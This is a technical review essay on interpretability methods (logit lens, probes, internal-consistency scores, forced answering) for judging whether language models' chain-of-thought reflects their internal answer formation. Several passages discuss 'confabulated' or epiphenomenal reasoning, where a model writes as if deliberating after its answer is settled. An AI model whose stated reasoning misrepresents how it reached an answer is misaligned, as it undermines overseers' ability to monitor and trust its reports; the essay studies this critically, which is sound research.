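The formula uses the correct answer, which may not be the model's own. The faulty rationale about Polly, for example, ends in "True" when the correct answer is "False". Even if the model had settled on "True" before writing a word, the lens would show a low probability for "False" throughout, and the text would never state "False". Both indicators would be 0 at every step, so the run would score perfect agreement. Across the 35 combinations for which the paper compares answers with and without a rationale, accuracy with a rationale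 averaged 68.6%, so wrong answers are too common to ignore.

The paper's other headline figure has a similar problem. Of 168,302 mismatch events, it classifies 58.0% as "confabulated" steps, in which the model has supposedly settled on its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deliberating. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and text disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, even if that probability is low. A step would therefore also qualify if the text had stated the correct answer and the lens showed almost no trace of it. By the paper's count, 85.4% of these events come from runs in which the lens did not reach the answer two or more steps ahead of the text. All 5,880 events from Gemma 3 27B were classified as confabulated because of how that model compresses its output scores, although excluding it only lowers the share to 56.5%.

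Some of the flat steps do follow a commitment. In a closer look at 1,704 of them, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.851. But the 58.0% is best understood as the share of mismatches during which the reading barely moved, and it doesn't measure how many of them came after a decision.

The researchers also tested whether the flat steps matter to the answer by replacing the text of such a step with text from another run. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for a randomly chosen step elsewhere. On PrOntoQA, however, replacing a flat step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. So for questions like the one about Polly, steps that look flat through the lens can still matter to the answer.

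A further test tried to show that the answer signal has a causal role. It took the unit vector $d$ for the answer token from the unembedding matrix and changed the hidden state to

$$\tilde h = h-\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

In the most affected case, 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. The researchers describe this as removing the answer's direction, which is accurate for $\alpha=1$. But they also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At $\alpha=10$, the component along $d$ is multiplied by $-9$, which reverses it and makes it much larger. Some of the printed outputs turn into repeated fragments of the answer word, so at least part of the effect may be general damage.

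The paper's checks against the tuned lens and Patchscopes do not settle these questions, because those methods looked for the same correct answer. Nearly all the disagreements between Patchscopes and the logit lens were steps where only Patchscopes found the answer. It does not follow, as the researchers infer, that the true agreement between hidden states and text is at least as high as they report. If the logit lens misses an answer that the text has not yet stated, the step counts as agreement, and correcting the error would lower the figure.

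One of their examples points to a more basic difficulty. Qwen2.5-14B was looking for the minimum of an expression and derived a bound of 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step, although the model had already done the mathematics. At the next step, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1.00. The lens seems to have detected the model stating the answer rather than finding it.

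### The answer or the next name

When a model weighs several candidate answers in its reasoning, it has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that seems to detect the final answer may therefore be detecting the next candidate the model will mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training the same kind of probe to predict the final answer and the next candidate mentioned, at the same positions.

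Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. The candidates all appear in the same role, so nothing on the surface gives the answer away. Han and colleagues kept the rationales that reached the correct answer and named a wrong candidate before the right one. They took the hidden state $x$ at the token just before that first wrong name. The probe scored each candidate $k$, with embedding $a_k$, by

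$$s_k=(Ux)^\top(Va_k),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are small trained matrices that reduce both vectors to four numbers. One version learned to predict the candidate named next, and the other the final answer.

In Qwen3.5-4B, over 353 puzzles, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing among all candidates. After subtracting these baselines, the gap between the two probes was about 70 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 57.5 points.

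Since the last layer has to produce the next token, one might expect the gap to appear only there. But it was present at every tested layer where the next mention was readable:

| Layer of Qwen3.5-4B | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 21.2% |
| 24 | 94.6% | 19.6% |
| 28 | 96.6% | 20.4% |
| 32 (last) | 96.6% | 22.1% |

Within a rationale, the final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, accuracy had fallen to 38.9%. An evaluation that included many positions just before the answer would make the probe look much better at detecting decisions than it is.

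A weak result for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too crude to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's embedding to the hidden states in varying amounts and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 22.1% with nothing added, 31.7% with a tenth of the embedding, and 97.5% with the full embedding. The probe would therefore have detected a moderate answer signal of that form, but the model could still hold the answer in another form that this probe cannot detect.

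Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states at layer 20 between two positions in the same rationale, each just before the model named a different candidate. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the copied state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. The information the probe reads at these positions is therefore a cause of the next name, but it had almost no effect on the final answer. The researchers call the experiment exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

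The option a model is about to mention is not always easier to read than its final answer. Han and colleagues ran a second comparison with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* at all positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At layer 22, over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by 23.0. Before the rationale had referred to any option, the final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. An imminent mention cannot explain these results, which support the claim by Boppana and colleagues that answers to MMLU questions are often readable early.

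The two comparisons differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions, so they cannot show what reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running both models on both tasks, but on DecisionDepth the new probes for the next mention failed to train. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B behaved like Qwen3-8B on MMLU, so the choice of model is a less likely explanation. The task may be the reason. Many MMLU questions need only recall, but Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing on DecisionDepth puzzles when it had to answer directly, so there may be no final answer to find halfway through a rationale for one of those puzzles.

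### What it takes to show that an answer is settled

Even a probe that clearly detects the final answer shows only what the model is likely to say. A settled answer should also survive the rest of the rationale. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, makes this requirement explicit. Let $A_j$ be 1 if the model gives the correct answer when interrupted after step $j$. The point of commitment is then

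$$k^*=\min\{k: A_j=1 \text{ for every } j\ge k\},$$

so a correct answer that later gives way to a wrong one does not count. Dalton applied this to three training stages of Olmo-3-7B on additions of four-digit and six-digit numbers. Among rationales that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum before the rationale began. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and recovered only near the end. By the halfway point, at most 18.8% of runs had reached a stable correct answer in any of the conditions. Yet linear probes could read the carried digits about equally well in two of the stages, with only a small drop in accuracy partway through the rationale.

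The models may still have had the sum despite the drop. As Dalton notes, a model interrupted partway through a column may give the partial result it was working on. Forced answering therefore has its own version of the next-mention problem, since the most recent text can keep a model from giving an answer it otherwise could.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) also interrupted rationales after every sentence, but tracked the model's own final answer. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. Depending on the benchmark, it came 43% to 68% of the way through the rationale in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 13% to 23% of the way through in Google's Gemma 4 26B. They left out questions the model could answer correctly without a rationale, so unlike the early readings on MMLU, these figures describe cases where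 the reasoning made a difference.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's rationales for competition mathematics problems. With a fifth of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because when the researchers altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, including any intact copies of the numbers. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. Their result suggests the weaker claim that the model rarely changes its answer if left alone, although the later text can still change it.

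Cox and colleagues provide the clearest case of a readable answer that was not settled. They trained probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to predict the final answer from the last token before the rationale. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model. Replacing the rationale with an ellipsis seldom changed the answers, so the rationale was rarely necessary. But when the researchers substituted a rationale containing an error that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its originally correct answers.

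Early signals can also influence behaviour. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from hidden states whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the direction they found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. This is good evidence that the signal contributes to the choice, though the wide range also shows how much the rest of the computation can matter.

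When a probe can read an answer, the model will therefore probably end with that answer on questions like these, about as often as the probe is right on new examples. To call the answer settled, researchers also need to show that the probe isn't just detecting the next answer the model will mention, that the model gives the same answer when interrupted there and at later points, and that it keeps the answer when the remaining text contradicts it. None of these studies runs all of these checks on the same rationales. The evidence is strongest for questions a model can answer from memory and weakest for those it has to work out step by step, as in PrOntoQA.

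Xie and colleagues compare the layers at the answer token, where the next word is the answer, so the two targets that Han and colleagues separate are the same. Even there, an answer that can be read from a layer may not be one the model has decided on. If layer 16 favours "True" but the model writes "False", it depends on what the later layers did whether the model had in any sense decided on "True" and then changed course.

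## Measuring disagreement between the layers' predictions

At the answer token, Xie and colleagues replaced the probes with the logit lens and condensed the layers' latent predictions into one internal consistency score per rationale. For a model with $L$ layers, where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the latent prediction of layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{L}$ the final prediction, it is

$$\mathrm{IC}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y^{\ell}=\hat y^{L}\}.$$

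Each term is 1 if the layer's prediction matches the final one and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring the faulty rationale about Polly means running Mistral-7B on the question and the rationale, stopping after "Polly is amenable", where the model is about to write "True", and applying the lens after each of the first 31 layers. The score is the fraction of those layers that give "True". If 24 did, it would be 24/31, or 0.77. The score weights all layers equally, so a mismatch at layer 3 counts as much as one at layer 30, and it ignores how strongly a layer prefers "True".

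### Correcting each layer's preference for one word

The raw latent predictions were unusable because some layers predicted the same word for almost every question. On PrOntoQA, Llama-2-7B's second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability of over 90% regardless of the context. Whether such a layer agreed with the final layer would depend only on whether the final answer was "True" or "False", not on the quality of the rationale.

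Xie and colleagues therefore gave each layer its own threshold, a method they took from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues. For each layer, they did the following:

1. They collected the layer's outputs for every question in the dataset.
2. For question $i$, they kept only the probabilities of the two answers and rescaled them to add up to one: $\hat p_i=\dfrac{p_i(\text{True})}{p_i(\text{True})+p_i(\text{False})}$.
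3. They took the median $t$ of these values.
4. They counted the latent prediction as "True" if $\hat p_i\ge t$ and as "False" otherwise.

Suppose the second-to-last layer gives "True" a probability of 0.93 and "False" 0.04 on the Polly question. The rescaled value is 0.96, so if the median over all questions is 0.97, the latent prediction counts as "False", even though the layer gave "True" a much higher probability. After balancing, a latent prediction shows how a question compares with the rest of the dataset, and it may differ from the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

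Let $s_i$ be the layer's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The softmax gives the rescaled value $\hat p_i=1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, which rises with $s_i$, so comparing $\hat p_i$ with its median is equivalent to comparing $s_i$ with its own median. The procedure therefore subtracts one constant per layer, which removes any bias toward either answer that is the same for all questions, but no other distortion.

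Rescaling also hides whether the layer gave either answer much probability. If a layer gives "True" a probability of 0.00003 and "False" 0.00002, the rescaled value for "True" is 0.6, and the layer counts as much as any other. Gupta and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B had to label a text as "positive" or "negative", its middle layers ranked "neutral" among their top predictions, although it was not one of the options. Comparing only the two permitted words would still have recorded a choice between them.

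The median is a sensible threshold only if half the correct answers are "True". In the original BoolQ validation set, 62% were (2,033 true items and 1,237 false ones), so Xie and colleagues discarded enough true items to balance it. On the full set, a layer that ranked every true item above every false one would still get 12% of the questions wrong, because the threshold would assign half of all questions to "False". A single new question has no useful median either, so scoring questions as they arrive would require thresholds from an earlier set of similar questions with a known balance of answers. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the measure requires no training, but it does require knowing that balance.

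### The two scores for Polly

Mistral-7B's sound rationale about Polly scored 0.875, or 28/32, and its faulty one 0.656, or 21/32. But the formula divides by 31 for a 32-layer model, and no whole number of matches out of 31 gives either score. Xie and colleagues also divide by the number of layers in the illustration that opens their paper, but they don't specify which 32 states they counted. The one extra state may be the last layer, which always matches itself. Without it, the formula would give 27/31 and 20/31, or 0.871 and 0.645. The extra state may instead be the one before the first layer, which encodes only the preceding token. That token is usually the same in every run, so all the values would tie with the median and count as "True".

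What the scores mean is less clear. The two rationales end in different answers, so a layer that gives the same latent prediction in both runs must match one of them and contradict the other. After the sound rationale, 28 of the 32 states gave "False". After the faulty one, 11 did. At least 17 must therefore have switched from "False" to "True" along with the text. The simplest division that fits the scores is this:

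| States | Number | After the sound rationale | After the faulty rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | 17 | False | True |
| Same in both runs | 11 | False | False |
| Same in both runs | 4 | True | True |
| Matches with the final answer | | 28 | 21 |

Under this division, no layer detects the invented link in the second rationale. The seven-match difference comes entirely from 15 states that do not depend on which rationale the model wrote. The 11 that stay at "False" might contain something the model computed from the question itself, which would make the higher score for the sound rationale informative. They might also reflect some accidental feature of the question that put it below those layers' medians. One question is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and other divisions would give the same scores.

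### Which answers have higher consistency

Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question after examples with only answers, and the question after examples that also include rationales. Averaged over all models and datasets, examples generally raised consistency, while having the model write a rationale lowered it. When the model wrote a rationale, wrong answers typically had lower consistency than right ones. The researchers present these results as plots, without exact averages.

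The difference between right and wrong answers is the most important of these findings for reliability, and the separate results for each model and dataset are better evidence for it than the average over all of them. BoolQ had less disagreement than the logic tasks, and the models also got more BoolQ questions right than PrOntoQA questions. Pooling these two datasets would therefore make right answers look more consistent even if consistency were unrelated to correctness within each dataset. The researchers also plot each model and dataset separately, which avoids this problem, but some of these comparisons have little data. For example, Mixtral got only about six of the 500 CoinFlip questions wrong with one rationale per question.

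They also plotted how often each layer's prediction matched the final one. The early layers were noisy, and agreement rose markedly in the middle layers and again in the final ones. Predictions varied more from layer to layer in Llama-2-7B than in the larger Mixtral, where they converged more reliably. The prompts contained only the question, so these curves describe direct answers and may not hold for answers that follow a rationale.

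Disagreement between early and final layers is normal in language models. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to read predictions from the layers of four models, including Llama-2-7B, as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early layers' top predictions. The early predictions were mostly very common words, which the researchers interpret as statistical guesses made before the model has taken in the context.

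### What uninformative layers add to the score

Balancing makes each layer give "True" for half the questions. Consider a layer whose predictions have nothing to do with the final answer, and let the final answer be "True" for a share $q$ of the questions. The layer then matches it with probability

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. A score of 0.5 is therefore what one would expect from a model whose middle layers contained nothing about the answer. Twelve uninformative layers and 20 that agree with the final answer give an average of $6+20=26$ matches out of 32, or 0.81. In general, if $k$ of the 32 states are uninformative and the rest agree, the expected score is

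$$\frac{k/2+(32-k)}{32}=1-\frac{k}{64}.$$

A model that never changed its answer can score well below 1 only because the answer first appeared in a late layer. Each additional layer before the answer appears lowers the score by about 1.6 percentage points.

Chance matches also make individual scores unreliable. If the 12 layers matched independently, the number of matches would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12/4}\approx1.7$. The two Polly rationales have the highest and lowest scores among those sampled. If the researchers chose them from 40 rationales, the number used in their voting experiments, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 4.3 standard deviations, or 7.5 matches. The actual gap was seven. The comparison is rough because errors in neighbouring layers tend to occur together, and early layers may respond similarly to every rationale for one question. But a gap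 of this size between two selected rationales is weak evidence that consistency distinguishes sound from faulty reasoning, and testing that requires many questions.

The floor of 0.5 applies only to questions with two options. With four options, 12 uninformative layers would contribute three matches on average instead of six, so the same 20 agreeing layers would give a score of 0.72. Scores from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable. Open questions, such as Josh's profit on the house, have no short list of answers for the rescaling step, and their answers may take several tokens. One would have to decide which token to compare and which alternatives to include.

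### Higher accuracy, lower consistency

Xie and colleagues report that rationales improve accuracy but reduce consistency, and that among rationales, higher consistency goes with correct answers. This looks contradictory, but the first statement compares two ways of prompting and the second compares rationales within one of them. Suppose a model gets 55% of questions right when it answers directly, with an average consistency of 0.82. With rationales it gets 75% right. The right answers have an average consistency of 0.76 and the wrong ones 0.64, so the overall average is

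$$0.75\times0.76+0.25\times0.64=0.73.$$

When a model writes a rationale before answering, accuracy rises and average consistency falls, but right answers are still more consistent than wrong ones. Consistency scores should therefore be compared only with scores from the same kind of prompt. A direct answer with a consistency of 0.80 may be less trustworthy than an answer with 0.75 that follows a rationale.

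These experiments only indirectly support the claim that rationales raised accuracy. The researchers infer it from the rising accuracy of their probes, and their results table includes no answers given without a rationale for comparison. Mehrafarin and Konstas's results make the claim plausible for many tasks, but on PrOntoQA all four models stayed close to chance even with a rationale, so rationales can't have helped much there.

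The researchers tentatively suggest that consistency drops because some rationales contain errors, which "confuse the model to make inconsistent predictions across layers". If errors were the only cause, correct rationales would not change consistency, and the average would fall only in proportion to the share of faulty ones. Mixtral's results on CoinFlip would be a good test. If 1.2% of its rationales were faulty and all of them had a consistency of zero, the average would fall by about one percentage point. A larger drop would need another cause. PrOntoQA provides a less clear test, because a faulty rationale has an even chance of ending in the right answer. A more general test would compare consistency for direct answers with consistency for correct rationales only, but the researchers did not report this comparison.

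Alternatively, consistency may drop because the model forms its answer in later layers when it has to take it from the text. When Llama-2-7B answers directly, it may guess early from superficial features of the question and keep that guess through the later layers, which gives high consistency without much accuracy. After a rationale, the answer depends on a conclusion written a few tokens earlier, which attention first has to bring to the current position. The layers before that step have little information about the answer and match the final one about half the time. If the answer appeared after 20 layers instead of 12, the expected score would fall from 0.81 to 0.69, even if every rationale were sound.

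*How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of the same model on PrOntoQA with worked examples and rationales, fits this explanation. In about the first half of the model, attention mainly moved information between related terms, such as two categories linked by a rule. Attention heads that write the answer to a reasoning step appeared only after the 16th of the model's 32 layers. If the same holds for the final "True" or "False", the first 16 layers would be largely uninformative, and an answer that all the later layers predicted would score about 0.75. The study also found heads in the first half that wrongly collected answers from the worked examples, so an early latent prediction may come from a different question even if it looks definite.

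But direct answers can form late too. Gupta and colleagues gave models four solved examples without rationales and tracked the ranks of the permitted answers across layers. These answers reached the top ranks within about the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them in the rest. To check this without a lens, the researchers copied the hidden state for a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it beyond a certain depth. Late assembly can therefore explain the drop only if rationales delay the choice further, which neither study measured.

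Both explanations may be partly right. If the average drop in consistency occurs where models almost never err, it must affect sound rationales too, and late assembly can explain that. Late assembly alone does not explain why wrong answers are less consistent than right ones. Faulty rationales would also have to delay the answer more than sound ones do, or conflict with something the model has already extracted from the question. The 11 layers that stayed at "False" for Polly may be an example of such a conflict. If conflict is the cause, consistency would partly measure whether the rationale's conclusion matches an answer reached without it, and would be useful only on questions where that other answer is better than a guess.

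### How much disagreement the lens itself can produce

These measurements assume that the logit lens reads the middle layers correctly. Belrose and colleagues identified two ways it can fail, and median balancing corrects only one of them. First, later layers may add roughly the same vector for every input, which the lens leaves out. Adding a constant offset at each layer fixes this, and subtracting a median does much the same for the choice between two words. Second, models may represent the same information differently at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the hidden states became less similar the further apart two layers were. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a matrix, but median balancing has nothing equivalent.

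Drift could make a layer that already encodes "False" look random or even favour "True". In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers like Mistral-7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. If drift made the first 20 layers of a model look random, the expected score would be 0.69 even if the model had encoded its final answer from the first layer onward. The logit lens works unusually badly on GPT-Neo models, so this error is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

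The choice of lens can also reverse a conclusion about how deep in the model a prediction settles. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer at which Pythia 12B's top prediction for an example stopped changing, and compared it with how long the model had taken to learn that example during training. One would expect predictions to settle later on examples that took longer to learn. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, it was −0.10 with the logit lens and 0.41 with the tuned lens. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, it was −0.34 and 0.59, respectively.

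Other results suggest that the lens does not create all the disagreement. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the worked examples had wrong answers, and they also found that some middle layers gave better answers than the last one. The tuned lens tends to hide such differences, so a difference that still appears is harder to dismiss. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in a layer-by-layer analysis of BoolQ and found no sign of a significant change in its results. That check was close to Xie and colleagues' setting, with single-token answers and two options, but it used 100 test prompts and a single training run, and it did not measure internal consistency.

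A tuned lens would not remove every preference for one answer. Gupta and colleagues used one throughout, and on the sentiment task Pythia-6.9B still ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer. Some of the imbalance that Xie and colleagues corrected may therefore come from the model's own computation rather than the lens. A layer can also contribute to the answer without favouring it under any such lens. Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. For example, a middle layer might encode that Polly is a yumpus, which is most of what the model needs, while its preference between "True" and "False" is still arbitrary.

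The lens could account for much of the noise in the early layers, and for part of the difference between prompts, since hidden states after a rationale may differ systematically from those after a bare question. It is less likely to explain the gap between right and wrong answers to the same kind of prompt, because Xie and colleagues used the same lens and thresholds for both. They did not report recomputing the scores with a tuned lens, which could show how much of each effect remains.

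Even with a perfect lens, very different computations could get the same score. In one run, the first 11 layers might give "True" and the next 20 "False", with "False" as the final answer. In another, the first 20 layers might give "False" and the next 11 "True", before the last layer switches back to "False". Both runs score 20/31, although the second came close to outputting "True". To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the order of the latent predictions and at what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add.

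## Attention and feed-forward patterns linked to the disagreement

To find the source of the disagreement, Xie and colleagues examined which earlier tokens attention draws on at the answer token, and which feed-forward layers push the hidden state towards the final answer. They studied Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, in runs with a written rationale. They propose that the layers that draw information from the rationale are not the layers that determine the output, so some of the information the middle layers gather goes unused.

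### What the answer token attends to

Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads, which work side by side. At the answer token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far and takes in information from each position according to its weight. Xie and colleagues divided the text into the context (the rules and facts), the question and the rationale. For a part $P$ of the text, the score of layer $\ell$ is

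$$A_\ell(P)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in P}a_i^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$, and $H$ is the number of heads. On the Polly question, the rationale's score adds up the weights on every token from "Polly is a jompus" to "Polly is not amenable", then averages the total over the heads.

In both models and on both datasets, the middle layers concentrated their attention on the question and the rationale. The paper shows this in histograms, without exact figures.

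Because the score is a sum, it favours longer passages. If the context has 150 tokens, the question 10 and the rationale 50, a head that spreads its weight evenly gives them 71%, 5% and 24%. Shortening the rationale to 25 tokens would reduce its share to 14%, even though the head would still spread its weight evenly. The context is usually the longest part in these datasets, so length doesn't explain why the question stands out. But the question and rationale are closer to the answer than the context is, and heads that favour recent text would produce some of the same pattern.

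*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar concentration in the middle layers. It examined three small models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while they wrote answers to mathematics problems. The ten heads that gave the most weight to the reasoning were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and layers 14 to 22 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Some heads in early layers also scored highly, but this was because the reasoning was long. These heads spread their weight almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions.

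Even a reliable attention score doesn't measure how much a head contributes to the answer. What a head adds to the hidden state depends on the weights and on what it copies from each position:

$$\sum_i a_i\,W_{OV}\,h_i,$$

where the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines which information the head transfers. A head can give most of its weight to a full stop and transfer almost nothing. Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter. If one head in a layer gives all its weight to the rationale and the other 31 give it 10%, the layer's score is 12.8%, hardly higher than if no head had specialised.

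### Value vectors and the probe

For the feed-forward layers, Xie and colleagues used a decomposition from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of value vectors, which training fixes once and for all. For each token, the layer adds them to the hidden state in varying amounts:

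$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i.$$

The value vector $v_i$ is the same for every input, but its coefficient $m_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$. The vector adds $m_i(x)\,(w\cdot v_i)$ to a token's score, where $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The dot product $w\cdot v_i$ shows which tokens the vector favours, and $m_i(x)$ shows how strongly the layer uses the vector for that input.

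Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for themes in the 30 words that each of a sample of value vectors promotes most. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students assigned 37% of the words to a theme in GPT-2 and 55% in a second model, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. The researchers also switched on ten vectors that promote harmless words by increasing their coefficients. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 from 58.5% to 30.8%. Value vectors can therefore affect what a model writes if their coefficients are large enough.

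To find the value vectors relevant to "True" and "False", Xie and colleagues used the linear probe that predicts the model's own answer from its last hidden state at the answer token. The probe's weights form a vector $p$ that points from "False" towards "True", and without an offset the prediction is "True" whenever $p\cdot h_L$ is positive. Its accuracy in five-fold cross-validation was as follows:

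| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 96.3% |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model answered "True", because a probe that always gave the more common answer could also score well. Training a probe was also unnecessary, because $w_{\text{True}}-w_{\text{False}}$, applied after the final normalisation, already gives the model's choice exactly. With 4,096 weights and about 500 questions, a trained probe can be accurate and still point in a noticeably different direction from $w_{\text{True}}-w_{\text{False}}$.

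The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between the probe vector and every value vector in the model,

$$\cos(p,v_i)=\frac{p\cdot v_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

and counted how many of the top 0.1% came from each layer. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 value vectors in each of its 32 layers, and Mistral-7B has 14,336. The selection therefore contains

$$0.001\times32\times11{,}008\approx352\quad\text{and}\quad0.001\times32\times14{,}336\approx459$$

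vectors. An even spread would put 11 in each layer of Llama and 14 in each layer of Mistral. Instead, the selected vectors clustered in the later layers.

Selecting a fixed percentage of vectors always yields the same number, however weakly they relate to the answer. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$, and exceeds 0.048 for one pair in a thousand. The paper gives no cut-off for similarity, so many of the selected vectors may be only weakly related to the probe. Random matches would be spread evenly over the layers, though, so chance doesn't explain the clustering.

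### What the selected vectors promote

Xie and colleagues list the words favoured by eight of the most similar vectors for each model and dataset. Some examples, with the layers counted from 1, are:

| Model and layer | Words the vector favours |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 20 | true, truth, correct, reality |
| Mistral-7B, 22 | positive, praise, affirm, triumph |
| Mistral-7B, 27 | Vern, verification, verify |
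| Mistral-7B, 32 | right, droit, rights |
| Llama-2-7B, 17 | confirm, yes, unfortunately |
| Llama-2-7B, 17 | positive, happy, bless |
| Llama-2-7B, 26 | tram, trig, trim |
| Llama-2-7B, 32 | tub, tap, tile |

The researchers take words such as "true" and "verification" to confirm that these vectors carry information crucial to the answer. In the list for Llama, the vectors related to truth or approval come from the middle of the model, while those from the last few layers mostly favour words that share letters, including words that begin like "True". Of the list's 16 entries, 11 come from layers 15 to 21. These are only the highest-ranked of some 352 vectors, and the others may well come from later layers. But the vectors most similar to the probe are close to the middle layers that attend to the rationale, which fits poorly with an explanation that requires the two to be far apart.

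The researchers also note that the value vectors consistently favour "True", and see this as a further reason to correct the layers' predictions for bias. But the selection method makes this pattern unavoidable, because the probe vector points towards "True" and the method keeps only the 0.1% of value vectors most similar to it. Vectors that favour "False" have strongly negative similarities, so the method excludes them.

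They draw a similar conclusion from a singular value decomposition, which finds the main direction shared by the 100 most similar vectors. This direction tended to favour negative words such as "false" and "not". But multiplying a singular vector by −1 gives an equally valid solution that favours the opposite words, so the result is not evidence of bias.

### What the similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores both the coefficient and the length of a value vector. The amount that a vector adds along the probe's direction is

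$$m_i(x)\,\lVert v_i\rVert\cos(p,v_i).$$

A vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.15 and a coefficient of 0.02 adds 0.003. Another vector of the same length, with a similarity of 0.04 and a coefficient of 2, adds 0.08, over 25 times as much. Yet the first could be in the top 0.1% by similarity when the second is not.

A vector that favours "True" pushes the model towards "False" when its coefficient is negative. This can happen in Llama and Mistral because their gated feed-forward layers compute each coefficient as a product of two terms. The same 352 vectors could therefore help produce either answer, and the layer counts would not show which.

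The count is also the same for every rationale, because it depends only on the model's fixed weights and on a single probe for the whole dataset. The value vectors and their similarities are identical after the sound Polly rationale and after the faulty one. Only the coefficients differ, and the method leaves them out. This half of the analysis therefore cannot explain why wrong answers have lower internal consistency than right ones.

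The attention scores could differ between rationales, but Xie and colleagues did not compare correct rationales with incorrect ones, or either with direct answers. They also did not remove any component to see whether the answer changed. Accuracy was close to chance on three of the four combinations of model and dataset. With one greedy rationale, Llama scored 51.7% on PrOntoQA and 52.4% on ProofWriter, and Mistral scored 55.3% and 65.6%, so the averages mix right and wrong answers in almost equal parts.

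### An ordinary division of labour

The pattern may simply be how a transformer answers any question whose answer depends on earlier text. At the answer token after the sound Polly rationale, the model must first retrieve "not amenable" from a few words back, which only attention can do. Only then can it combine this with the question and convert the result into the word "False". Even a model that was always right would retrieve the information first and convert it later, with the information remaining in the running sum in between.

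The late clustering also has a simple explanation. The probe comes from the last hidden state, so its direction matches the form the last layer uses. Later layers write in that form because the unembedding comes next. If earlier layers represent the same information differently, as Belrose and colleagues found, their value vectors will be less similar to the probe even when they help determine the answer.

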